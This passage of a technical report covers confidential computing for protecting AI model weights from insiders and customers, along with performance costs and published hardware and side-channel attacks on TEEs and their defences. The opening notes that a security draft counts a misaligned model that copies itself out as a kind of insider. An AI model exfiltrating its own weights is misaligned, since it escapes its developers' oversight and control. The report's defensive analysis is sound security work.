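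The draft acknowledges that much still depends on people. Private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. It also counts a misaligned model that might try to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures specifically for that threat.

### Two ways to protect weights before deployment

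Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the gap between training and deployment the "pre-provisioning" stage. Their white paper is about inference, so it only briefly describes two ways to deal with the unencrypted weights that exist at this stage.

The first approach is to harden the servers that train the model, finish it and encrypt it for deployment, and then to destroy the unencrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "best-effort". Staff who run those servers can still reach the weights during this work, and training a large model can take months. Destruction is also hard to prove, because attestation can establish which program a machine is running but not whether someone copied the weights earlier. Later fine-tuning would have to start from the encrypted weights inside a TEE, or it would create unencrypted copies again.

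The second way is to train inside a TEE from the beginning. An attested training program would generate the encryption key, encrypt every checkpoint before writing it to storage, and prepare the finished model for inference without releasing it. Staff could start or stop a run and read its reported measurements, but could not open a checkpoint. Large training runs lose machines fairly often, so replacement TEEs would need to obtain the key. The rules for releasing the key would need the same controls as those for an inference key server.

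Training code is much larger than a loader and changes more often. An engineer investigating a failed run normally wants to inspect the numbers inside it, which a TEE prevents. The program also has to report some measurements of progress, and a dishonest engineer could hide pieces of the weights in them. Confidential training would therefore still need code review and output limits.

### Whether confidential training is ready

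Confidential training does not look ready at frontier scale. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* states that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs do not support confidential computing for large training runs and that Blackwell is only beginning to address this. NVIDIA describes a rack-scale TEE for its Rubin platform, but the largest training runs use many racks, so the network between racks would need protection too. The white paper from Pattern Labs and Anthropic leaves out even the links between accelerators.

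Developers that use other chips are further from being able to protect weights from their own staff in this way. Public documentation for Google's TPUs and for Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia did not show memory encryption on the chip comparable to NVIDIA's. Anthropic, which uses all of these, could restrict its most sensitive training to suitable NVIDIA hardware, but it would give up much of the flexibility it gets from using several suppliers.

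Training across several sites creates a further difficulty because Thiergart and colleagues do not allow a direct network connection between two Weight Enclaves. Anything above the output limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Many training methods exchange gradients at every step, and a full set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. As a speculative alternative, the draft describes a form of reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day by physical delivery. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may prove infeasible without a network connection.

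No developer appears to have reported training a frontier model entirely inside TEEs. Anthropic proposed a feasibility study of the idea but chose other projects instead.

### What the developers disclose about staff access

Anthropic has published the most detail of the three leading American developers covered here. It requires a second employee to approve access to weights, which makes it harder for one person to take them unnoticed, but staff can still get access if a colleague agrees. Anthropic does not claim that its current protections stop sophisticated insiders, and it has not said that the trusted loader or the independent key servers are in production.

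OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to the storage for its research models' weights required approval from more than one person, the same kind of control as Anthropic's second approval. In a May 2024 post, *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, OpenAI had called on the industry to extend trusted computing from the host's processor into AI accelerators, but it did not say that its own servers worked this way.

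Google DeepMind came closest to describing weights that its own staff could not reach. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the highest security level in the first version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities". At that level the weights would be "generally not accessible to humans, even non-unilaterally", meaning that even several employees acting together could not normally access them. This was a standard for future models, and TPUs still did not support confidential computing in October 2025. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so the wording may no longer apply.

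As of October 2026, none of the three companies appears to have claimed to run a TEE that keeps its weights from its own staff. The evidence for this is stronger for Anthropic, which regularly publishes reports on its security, than for the other two, whose statements on the subject date from 2024. Any of them may have undisclosed controls. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO for contributing to the SL5 draft, but note that neither necessarily endorses all of it.

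### Linwei Ding and the limits of a TEE

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is one of the best-documented examples of an insider stealing from an AI developer. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

According to the US Justice Department, Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential information about the hardware and software in Google's AI data centres, including the design of its TPUs and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. He did not steal model weights. Prosecutors said he copied material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account.

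A TEE for inference would not have stopped him, because the documents were never inside an inference server and he could open them as part of his job. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that technical know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, while weights can stay on a few secured servers. The report mainly recommends dividing up the information so that fewer people know all of it.

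The size of the stolen material also matters. One of RAND's example limits on data leaving a server that holds weights is 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, two thousand pages of plain text, perhaps 6 megabytes, would get out in about 15 hours, and the 250 gigabytes in the earlier example would take about 71 years.

If Ding had wanted weights, a TEE might have helped protect them, but only if he had no access to an unencrypted checkpoint and no role in approving the code or releasing the key. Protecting weights also protects some know-how, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. Protecting know-how may also help protect weights, because details of Google's chips could help an attacker look for flaws in the machines that hold its weights.

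## Proprietary models on customers' hardware

A developer that ships its model to a customer's data centre gives the customer physical control of the machines that run it. Customers want the model on their own hardware because much of their most sensitive information, such as patient records and market research, is outside the public cloud. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, their usual alternatives are to build their own model or use an open one. Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that some customers insist on infrastructure they control, including clouds that stay within one country's jurisdiction.

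When a customer runs a proprietary model on its own hardware, the developer has to protect the weights from that customer. Once the weights leave the developer's servers, the developer has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it. Confidential computing could provide such a means.

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' hardware, which server makers and software companies can build on. In one version, the model runs in a single confidential virtual machine. The other version uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across a cluster of servers. Programs on an ordinary Kubernetes server share one operating system kernel. Confidential Containers gives each group of programs its own small confidential virtual machine with a stripped-down operating system, so existing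 applications can run in it without being rewritten.

### Who controls what

NVIDIA divides the work among seven parties and puts all of them outside the TEE. The table follows the virtual machine version.

| Party | What it controls | What NVIDIA denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the contents of the guest image, the rules for releasing the key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operating logs |
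| Enterprise data owner | Which data may enter the service, who may use it, how long data is kept | Unencrypted weights, model keys, the model's internals |
| Platform operator | The physical machines, firmware, network, storage and monitoring | Unencrypted weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Confidential computing software provider | The code that starts the guest image, the attestation client, the measurement tools | Production model keys, unless it runs the key-release service |
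| Application developer | The gateway, the user interface, the handling of prompts | Unencrypted weights, model keys |
| Key-release authority | The reference values, the verification policy, the key store | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Prompts and files | The model's internals, administrative control |

A hospital that ran a model on its own servers would probably be the data owner, platform operator and application developer, and its doctors would be the end users. Combining these roles does not weaken the design, because NVIDIA's design denies all three access to the unencrypted weights. The model's developer would have a serious problem if the hospital were also the key-release authority, because it would then hold both the encrypted weights and their key.

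NVIDIA keeps the two apart by default but does not say which company should act as the key-release authority. That authority has to be the developer, or someone the developer trusts, to keep the weights from the customer.

In the container version, by contrast, NVIDIA says the software provider supplies the guest operating system and the model provider supplies the serving code that runs on it. NVIDIA's design does not give the software provider access to unencrypted weights, but a backdoor in the operating system could still expose them. A developer that chooses containers therefore also has to vet the software provider.

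NVIDIA says the parties can reach agreement without unrestricted access to each other's source code. They agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections, logging rules, attestation evidence and the policy for releasing the key. NVIDIA acknowledges that high-assurance deployments may still need a source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds.

The customer takes a risk too, because it gives its most private data to a program it may not be able to inspect. But it owns the network and can block every connection it has not approved, which a cloud user cannot do. The program must still reach the key-release authority at least once, and a dishonest developer could try to hide data in that traffic. The program has received no prompts at startup, so the customer can remove most of this risk by closing the connection after the key arrives.

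### From evidence to key

The developer encrypts the weights before shipping them. The key stays with a key broker, the program that carries out the key-release authority's policy. In the container version, NVIDIA describes the release in seven steps:

1. The confidential virtual machine starts on the customer's server. A program inside it, the attestation agent, contacts the key broker.
2. The agent collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to the broker.
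3. The broker forwards the evidence to a separate attestation service.
4. The attestation service compares the measurements with reference values, the measurements known to be good. It can pass specialized evidence to the chip makers' own services, such as NVIDIA's or Intel's.
5. If everything matches, the broker gives the agent a token.
6. The agent uses the token to request the model key. The broker fetches the key from its key store and delivers it to a second program inside the virtual machine.
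7. That program hands the key to the container that runs the model, which decrypts the weights in protected memory.

In simplified form, the processor provides *E*₁ = Sign₁(*m*, *c*, *n*, *pk*) and the GPU provides *E*₂ = Sign₂(*g*, *n*). *m* is the software's measurement, *c* is the virtual machine's configuration, *g* is the GPU's firmware and mode, *n* is the nonce, and *pk* is the virtual machine's temporary public key. The broker returns the model key *K*, encrypted as Enc(*pk*, *K*), only if both signatures are valid and *m*, *c* and *g* match the reference values.

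The developer needs evidence from both the processor and the GPU. If the broker checked only the processor, the customer could attach a GPU with its confidential mode switched off and read the weights from its memory. If the broker checked only the GPU, the customer could load its own program into the virtual machine and request the key for that program.

The nonce shows that both reports are new, but it does not prove that the two chips are in the same server, because the customer could relay the nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere. The software in the virtual machine should prevent this, because it sets up the encrypted session with the GPU and collects the GPU's report itself. The processor's report covers that software.

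The GPU's signature depends on a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacturing. NVIDIA says this key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. Attestation typically happens once, when the workload starts, so it adds no delay to individual requests, but the broker does not normally check a machine again while the model is running.

### What the architecture excludes

The architecture is meant to stop the customer's administrators from reading the virtual machine's memory, copying unencrypted weights from disk, extracting keys from the places where virtual machines ordinarily store secrets, and attaching standard debugging tools. NVIDIA lists six threats that it does not cover:

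- A malicious guest image from the model provider. This endangers the customer's prompts, because a dishonest developer could ship software that copies them.
- Vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine. A customer who wants the weights can send the model any number of crafted requests to look for a flaw, and the developer may never learn of the attempts.
- Payload logging by the application. An application can write prompts and replies to an ordinary log file. The customer can largely control this, since it sets the logging policy and often writes the application.
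- A compromised attestation or key-release administrator. Someone in this position could approve a program that copies the weights, or release the key directly.
- Side channels. The customer controls the host, so it can run its own measuring software next to the virtual machine for months.
- Physical attack.

The platform operator can also interrupt the service at any time, but this does little harm to the developer when the operator is the customer. For the container version, NVIDIA excludes isolation that relies on software alone and leaves it to applications to encrypt the network connections between them.

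A customer could obtain the weights through four of the six threats: vulnerable code, a compromised administrator, side channels and physical attack. A developer can reduce the first two by keeping its code small and dividing control of the key broker, much as it would to protect the weights from its own staff. It has far less influence over what the customer does to the machine.

### When the adversary owns the building

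A cloud provider also has physical access to its servers, but an employee would have to get past guards, cameras and colleagues to open one, and the company itself would risk losing its other customers' trust by doing so. On a customer's own premises, the adversary is the customer, who controls the guards and cameras. The customer can take a server out of service for weeks, buy identical machines to practise on and hire a laboratory to help, without the developer noticing anything unusual.

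Attestation offers little help here because it cannot detect a passive probe on the memory bus. A customer who extracted a chip's attestation key could also forge the evidence. A customer who copied the weights even once could keep them after the contract ended and run them on any hardware.

NVIDIA's wording reflects this limit. People with privileged access, including data-centre staff, should not see the weights "through normal platform control". That promise is useful against a customer's dishonest system administrator, who has remote access and perhaps a few minutes alone with a server, but much weaker against the customer as an organization, especially a government or a state-backed company. RAND made protection against physical attack a condition for TEEs at SL4, so a deployment whose threat model excludes such attacks does not meet that level.

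The developer could also reduce the risk by requiring seals on the servers and visits to the customer's site, much as Apple seals its Private Cloud Compute servers and inspects them on arrival. It could also ship only models it could tolerate losing. A customer that depends on the developer for updates and support has more to lose by breaking the contract, so the contract still matters even with the best hardware available.

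### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

NVIDIA's architecture leaves the terms of the key-release policy to the parties. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company that partners with NVIDIA on the architecture, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which gives developers a common way to set and enforce such terms. A developer can use it to decide when and where someone else's machine may decrypt the developer's weights. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model, whereas the new standard "protects the model from the customer".

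The weights stay encrypted until the customer's infrastructure proves that it meets conditions the developer has approved. Much as in NVIDIA's architecture, a key broker checks evidence from the processor, and from the GPU if the conditions require it. It also checks whether the certificates behind that evidence have been revoked. The broker releases the decryption key only if every check passes.

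A developer that made GPU evidence optional would weaken its own protection, for the same reason that a broker should not rely on CPU evidence alone. Optional GPU evidence makes sense for a model that runs only on a CPU.

The developer can also withdraw access later, for example if a customer breaks the contract or researchers find a flaw in an approved chip. Withdrawal should work well against a workload that has not started, because the broker can refuse the key. But a workload that is already running has the key and the decrypted weights in its memory. If it attested only at startup, the customer could keep it running after the developer withdrew access.

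A developer could close this gap by having the workload attest again every *T* hours and erase the weights if the broker refuses. Access would then end at most *T* hours after withdrawal, provided the measured software enforces the rule and has a clock the customer cannot stop. A short *T* gives the developer more control but makes the customer's service depend on a reliable connection to the broker. This would not recover weights the customer had already extracted.

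OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its software development kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which is good evidence that the build is reproducible. Because the AMD and Intel runs were in the cloud, they did not test the standard against a hostile owner with physical access.

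The public test suite has 91 tests in four conformance levels: 32 at the first, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. All of them pass, but they use synthetic evidence and synthetic certificate roots, and they skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. OPAQUE's quickstart demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder instead of a real key.

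Passing all 91 tests confirms that the code follows the protocol, but not that a particular server would keep the weights secret. Pogorelec notes that checking this requires a separate test on the machine the developer plans to use. OPAQUE also acknowledges that a valid signature does not show whether the attestation key was authorized or stolen. It cites published research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

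The standard is still a developer preview. So far, it mainly provides a shared format for terms that each developer would otherwise have to implement in its own software. This may be especially useful to companies that have fine-tuned an open model on their own data but lack a frontier developer's security staff.

### The effect on speed

Customers may hesitate to protect a developer's weights if doing so makes the model much slower. In tests on two generations of NVIDIA hardware, throughput (the number of tokens a system produces per second) usually fell by less than 10%, but badly configured software can reduce it by more than a third.

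| Test | Hardware | Model and load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Llama 2, various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7; 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | About 1.5% |
| Same | Eight B200s | Same | 2.8–3.6% |
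| Same | One B200, unmodified serving software | Qwen3-8B; 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Same | Eight B200s | Training two in-house models | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA (the vendor's own figures) | HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B; 4 to 256 requests at once, 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | 1.0–7.5% |

The overhead on the H100 shrank as batches and inputs grew. Chrapek and colleagues compare these figures with homomorphic encryption, which can make a computation up to 10,000 times slower.

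Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the B200 tests in June 2026 on one server with an Intel processor. Their employer may have a commercial interest in low figures, but they controlled the comparison carefully. Each pair of runs used the same disks, GPUs and model files, and differed only in whether confidential computing was on. They also explain what takes up the time.

Most of the avoidable delay comes from the CPU sending instructions to the GPU. The encrypted control channel raised the time for each submission of work from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, an increase of about 12.25. If producing the next token for every request in a batch takes *s* submissions, confidential computing adds roughly 12.25 × *s* microseconds to that step.

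Asad and Grunseid checked this with Qwen3.5-9B on one B200. The serving software made about 185 submissions per step, so the predicted delay was 2.27 milliseconds, and they measured 2.28. With eight concurrent requests, the delay cut throughput by one third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

Software can avoid much of this slowdown by recording a sequence of GPU operations and submitting them together. In a synthetic test with 181 operations per step, confidential computing made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor submitted the operations individually, but only 4 percent longer when it submitted them as a single recording.

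The losses of 34 to 39 percent have a related cause. Serving software normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one, but confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for that copy. After Asad and Grunseid installed patches that keep the copying from holding up the GPU, a single-GPU server running a 72-billion-weight model lost less than 1 percent in most of their tests.

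Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up. Encrypting the NVLink connections reduced their bandwidth by about 10 to 18 percent, and the effect on a model depends on how often its GPUs exchange results. When Asad and Grunseid split every layer of MiniMax-M2.7 across GPUs, the performance loss grew from 9 percent with 4,000-token inputs to 14.5 percent with 32,000-token inputs. With a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, they did not split the layers that compare tokens with one another, and the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent over the same range of input lengths.

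Protection also reduces performance proportionally more when replies are short. With 1,024-token inputs to MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss was about 14 percent for 256-token replies and in the low single digits for 2,048-token replies. A customer who uses a model to classify documents with one-word answers would probably lose a larger share of performance than one who uses it to write reports.

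NVIDIA's figures for its newer B300 systems are broadly similar to these. The company advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, but its worst result was 92.5 percent, with 128 simultaneous requests and short inputs. NVIDIA used serving software that contained fixes for confidential mode, so a customer with an older version could see considerably worse performance.

Both Blackwell comparisons were between virtual machines with and without protection, so they leave out the slowdown from virtualization. Chrapek and colleagues found that an ordinary virtual machine reduced performance by 1.8 to 5.4 percent compared with running directly on the hardware, but they tested processors without GPUs. A customer who currently runs models without virtual machines should expect slowdowns from both virtualization and protection.

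For a small model, a customer may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on Intel CPUs under TDX, with 1,024 tokens of input and 128 of output. On one CPU, performance was 5.5 to 10.7 percent lower than on an unvirtualized machine. With two CPUs, the loss was 12 to 24 percent, partly because the link between them is also encrypted. The 70-billion-weight version did not fit in one CPU's memory and ran slower than one token every 200 milliseconds, the minimum speed the researchers set based on how fast people read. They conclude that CPUs can be cheaper or more secure than GPUs for some uses, but that will rarely help with a frontier model.

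Loading the weights is the only step that becomes much slower. In one of the B200 tests, data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without. At those rates, a terabyte of weights would take almost five minutes to cross a single link with protection, compared with about 20 seconds without it. The weights then stay in the GPU's memory, so the delay occurs only at startup, but it lengthens every restart and replacement. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes.

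### Eight GPUs per workload

One protected workload can span up to eight GPUs on NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 systems. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight provide about 1.46 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights would not fit at two bytes per weight, but at one byte it would take 1 terabyte and leave about 460 gigabytes for intermediate data from requests in progress. Confidential mode reserves only 700 megabytes on each GPU.

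The limit therefore excludes few models of ordinary size, but it matters for the largest, which have several trillion weights. Their developers could store each weight in fewer bits, ship a smaller model, or divide the model among several servers. With several servers, each TEE would have to attest and obtain the key, and the network between them would need encryption that the customer could not remove. Asad and Grunseid consider transfers between servers inherently harder under confidential computing and did not measure them, so the single-digit losses in the table apply only within one server. NVIDIA's rack-scale TEE for Rubin should raise the limit for customers who buy that generation.

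### Frontier models at customer sites

NVIDIA presents its architecture as a way to deploy "proprietary frontier models" but does not name a developer that has used it to ship one. Its 14 listed partners include Dell, HPE, Red Hat and OPAQUE, and none is a leading frontier developer. The list is weak evidence about whether frontier developers use the design, because they could do so without being partners.

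Google is the clearest candidate. In April 2025 it announced that customers would be able to run its Gemini models in their own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, on NVIDIA Blackwell systems with confidential computing. The planned hardware is the right kind for protecting weights from a customer, but how well it protects them in practice depends on who runs the key broker, which measurements the broker accepts and whether it requires evidence from every GPU.

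Some customers of Google Distributed Cloud keep their site disconnected from outside networks. A workload there cannot contact a key broker on the developer's premises, so either the broker has to be in the customer's building or the key has to arrive on a physical device. In both cases the customer has the hardware that protects the key as well as the hardware that runs the model. The developer also cannot withdraw access remotely, unless the key expires and someone has to bring a new one.

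## Published attacks, and whether each exposes prompts or weights

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from their TEEs' security guarantees. In 2025, two research groups showed that such attacks have become cheap. Other researchers have recovered prompts using only software on the host, or recovered parts of a model from its ordinary outputs. Few of these researchers tried to steal weights from a TEE, so the risk to weights often has to be inferred from the keys they obtained.

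### Reading the memory bus

Data travels between a server's processor and its main memory over the memory bus. A TEE encrypts the data before it leaves the processor. An attacker who can open the machine can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot to watch or alter the traffic.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that observed only memory addresses, which were unencrypted. The addresses revealed which parts of memory a program used, but not their contents. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the TEE.fail attack, reports that earlier work put the cost of an interposer setup at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

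The newer attacks also exploit how servers encrypt memory. SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs, originally used stronger encryption on PCs but could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel switched its server processors to deterministic encryption. With a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker who can predict what a program might store there can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and look up what the program actually stored.

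Signing code is vulnerable to this because it often uses a few bits of a secret number to choose each value it looks up in a small table. An attacker who matches the ciphertexts to table entries can recover the secret number and compute the signing key from it.

WireTap, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, used this weakness against SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment costs under $1,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Large models usually run in confidential virtual machines, so WireTap would matter most to a service that keeps its key server, or some other small program, in SGX.

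Battering RAM costs even less, using an interposer that researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built for under 50 euros. The interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this breaks both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on DDR4 systems. On SGX, the researchers could read and write protected memory at will, which would expose any prompt or weight key stored there.

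TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fifth-generation Intel Xeon machine after observing only one signing operation. Intel's own system rated the machine as fully up to date. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a widely used cryptography library running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide traffic on the memory bus.

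The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system kernel, and the attack takes about three minutes (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). A hostile host already controls the kernel, so this condition mainly protects against someone who gets into the data centre without administrative access.

None of these attacks reads a GPU's own memory, which is in the same package as the chip and does not use the server's memory bus. It would also be difficult to use a dictionary to copy weights from the bus as they load, because a 16-byte block holding eight weights has far too many possible values. Keys are an easier target. Chuang and colleagues took one program's private key directly from SGX and used it to obtain the master key for Secret, a blockchain network. In confidential inference, a TEE uses a similar private key to receive prompts or the weight key. If its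 code were vulnerable in the same way, an attacker could decrypt either with that private key.

### What a stolen attestation key gives an attacker

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an ordinary computer pass for a TEE. The attacker generates a key pair with public key *pk*ₐ and uses the stolen key to compute Sign(*m*, *c*, *n*, *pk*ₐ), where *m*, *c* and *n* are the measurement, configuration and nonce that the key server expects. The key server then returns the weight key *K* encrypted as Enc(*pk*ₐ, *K*).

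The attacker also needs the encrypted weights. A cloud host or a customer running the model usually has them in storage already, while an outsider would have to steal them. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attestation key can come from a machine the attacker bought, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the servers that run the model. One successful request to the key server exposes the entire model permanently.

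Prompts are exposed only if users' traffic also reaches the false machine. To arrange that, the attacker has to control a load balancer or part of the network, or add the machine to the service's fleet. An operator or host may be able to do this, but an outsider would find it much harder. The attacker could then read new prompts until someone noticed. Prompts recorded earlier would stay encrypted, because the attestation key signs evidence and cannot decrypt them.

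Requiring evidence from the GPU as well may not help. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. When the processor report is forged, there is no assurance that the measured software linking the processor to the GPU is running. They tested two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for confidential containers, including a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection, so users of the language model would have sent their prompts to an unprotected machine. Apple's two independent roots of trust help only if the evidence rules out the use of an attestation from another computer.

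### The chip makers' response

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption is not meant to prevent such physical attacks, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept this position in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

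Intel offers an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that adds protection against the kind of redirection used in Battering RAM. An integrity check would not detect an interposer that only reads memory traffic, as in TEE.fail, because the interposer changes nothing in memory. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

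The most practical remedy is to verify the processor's location. Each processor has its own certificate, which Intel says platform owners can use to show which machines they control. A key server could then release keys only to processors in guarded buildings. Several blockchain services began adding such checks after TEE.fail. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, advises judging a TEE's physical surroundings separately from its attestation.

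An approved list of processors would stop an attacker from using a key taken from a server bought elsewhere. It would be much less useful when the model runs on a customer's own hardware, because the approved processors would be in the customer's building. A customer who rents cloud servers and relies on the list is trusting the provider's physical security. KU Leuven points out that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could get the necessary access, and says Battering RAM leaves no trace.

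### Size and timing of encrypted replies

Someone who can observe only the network may still learn something about a prompt. Many services send each token of a reply as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text, but the size of each packet can reveal the length of its token.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained language models to guess replies from these lengths. They accurately reconstructed 29 percent of an assistant's replies and inferred the topic of 55 percent. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used packet sizes and timings to identify conversations about a chosen topic, and tested the attack on 28 models.

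A TEE does not prevent this, because the information leaks after the encrypted reply leaves the TEE. A service can counter the attack by padding packets to a standard size, which uses more bandwidth, or by sending several tokens together, which adds delay. The attack does not expose weights, since packet sizes depend on the reply's text.

### Prompts recovered from the tokenizer's lookups

The host can learn much more by watching how software inside a TEE uses memory. Before a model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer converts the text into numbered tokens by looking up pieces of it in a table. This normally happens on the CPU, even if the model runs on a GPU. The text determines which table entries the tokenizer reads, so a list of those entries can reveal the prompt.

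*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) recovered prompts this way from confidential virtual machines protected by Intel TDX. The attack assumes a malicious cloud host with full control of the hypervisor but no physical access. The host cannot read the virtual machine's memory, but it can still manage memory pages and share the processor's caches. The researchers combined these two abilities to determine which 64-byte sections of memory the tokenizer used.

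An attacker first has to find the tokenizer's table in memory. For Meta's Llama 3.2, this took about six hours and roughly four thousand prompts, and the result stayed valid until the program restarted. With the table found, the attacker could recover a user's prompt by observing it once.

The attack was tested on 500 single-sentence questions, with another language model cleaning up the recovered text. It recovered 287 questions perfectly from Llama 3.2 and 316 from Google's Gemma 3. Each result was also scored as 1 − *d*/*L*, where *d* is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the recovered text into the original and *L* is the length of the longer text. The average score was 91.5 percent for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3.

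Another test used 500 invented personal profiles as prompts. The researchers recovered the complete credit card details from 79.2 percent of them with Llama and 93.6 percent with Gemma. Tokenizing the questions under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 milliseconds with Gemma, so a user would probably not notice the delay.

These tests used small models on a virtual machine with one processor core and no GPU. A busy server that tokenizes many prompts at once would probably be harder to observe. The attacker also needs the model's vocabulary, which is usually public for models built on open models. Keeping the vocabulary private would block the attack in its current form.

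The attack needs no access to the weights and works even if they are encrypted. It does not reveal them either, because it records only which table entries the tokenizer reads. Matrix multiplication leaks much less this way than text lookup, since the program generally reads the same weights in the same order whatever their values. Some software speeds up a model by skipping parts that matter little for a given input, so which memory it reads again depends on the prompt. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes an attack that extracts tokens from such systems.

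Replies can leak when token numbers are converted back to text. Hornetz and colleagues outline a version of their attack for replies, and *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes how replies can be reconstructed from cache activity on local machines.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the TEE can prevent this kind of leak if it follows Intel's guidance on side channels, which leaves the tokenizer's developers to implement the protection.

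### OTRO's defence and its cost

Oblivious RAM, or ORAM, hides which item a program reads by moving data around and adding dummy reads. Hornetz and colleagues tested a lookup table built this way. Each lookup took 53 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds, and they considered the slowdown acceptable for short prompts. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *OTRO*. In their tests, a tuned version of the same approach made the entire tokenizer about 19 times slower, and users waited an average of 3.1 times as long for the first token.

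The paper's own design, OTRO, uses a simpler kind of ORAM. It stores the table in a secret random order and keeps recently used entries in a small protected area called a stash. Each lookup scans the whole stash and reads one position in the table. If the entry is already in the stash, the program reads a dummy position, so the host sees the same pattern either way.

After *s* lookups the table needs a new random order, and reshuffling *N* entries takes time proportional to *N* log² *N*. Because a tokenizer never changes its table, OTRO can avoid most of the wait by keeping several differently shuffled copies and using some for lookups while it reshuffles others. It also divides long prompts into chunks so that the CPU can tokenize one chunk while the GPU processes the previous one.

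Lee and colleagues tested OTRO under TDX with an NVIDIA H100. With a 2,000-word prompt, three of the four models took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long to produce the first token as they did on an unprotected system, although the total wait was only about 260 milliseconds. With a 100,000-word prompt, OTRO was 2 to 4 percent faster than the unprotected system because it overlaps work on the CPU and GPU, which an unprotected server could presumably do too. In a serving test with Llama 3.1, throughput at full load fell by no more than 2 percent.

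The fourth model, a small version of Gemma, processed prompts too quickly for the reshuffling to keep up. With long prompts, its first token still took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long. OTRO also needs 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of extra memory for the tokenizer, a small amount for a server that runs large models.

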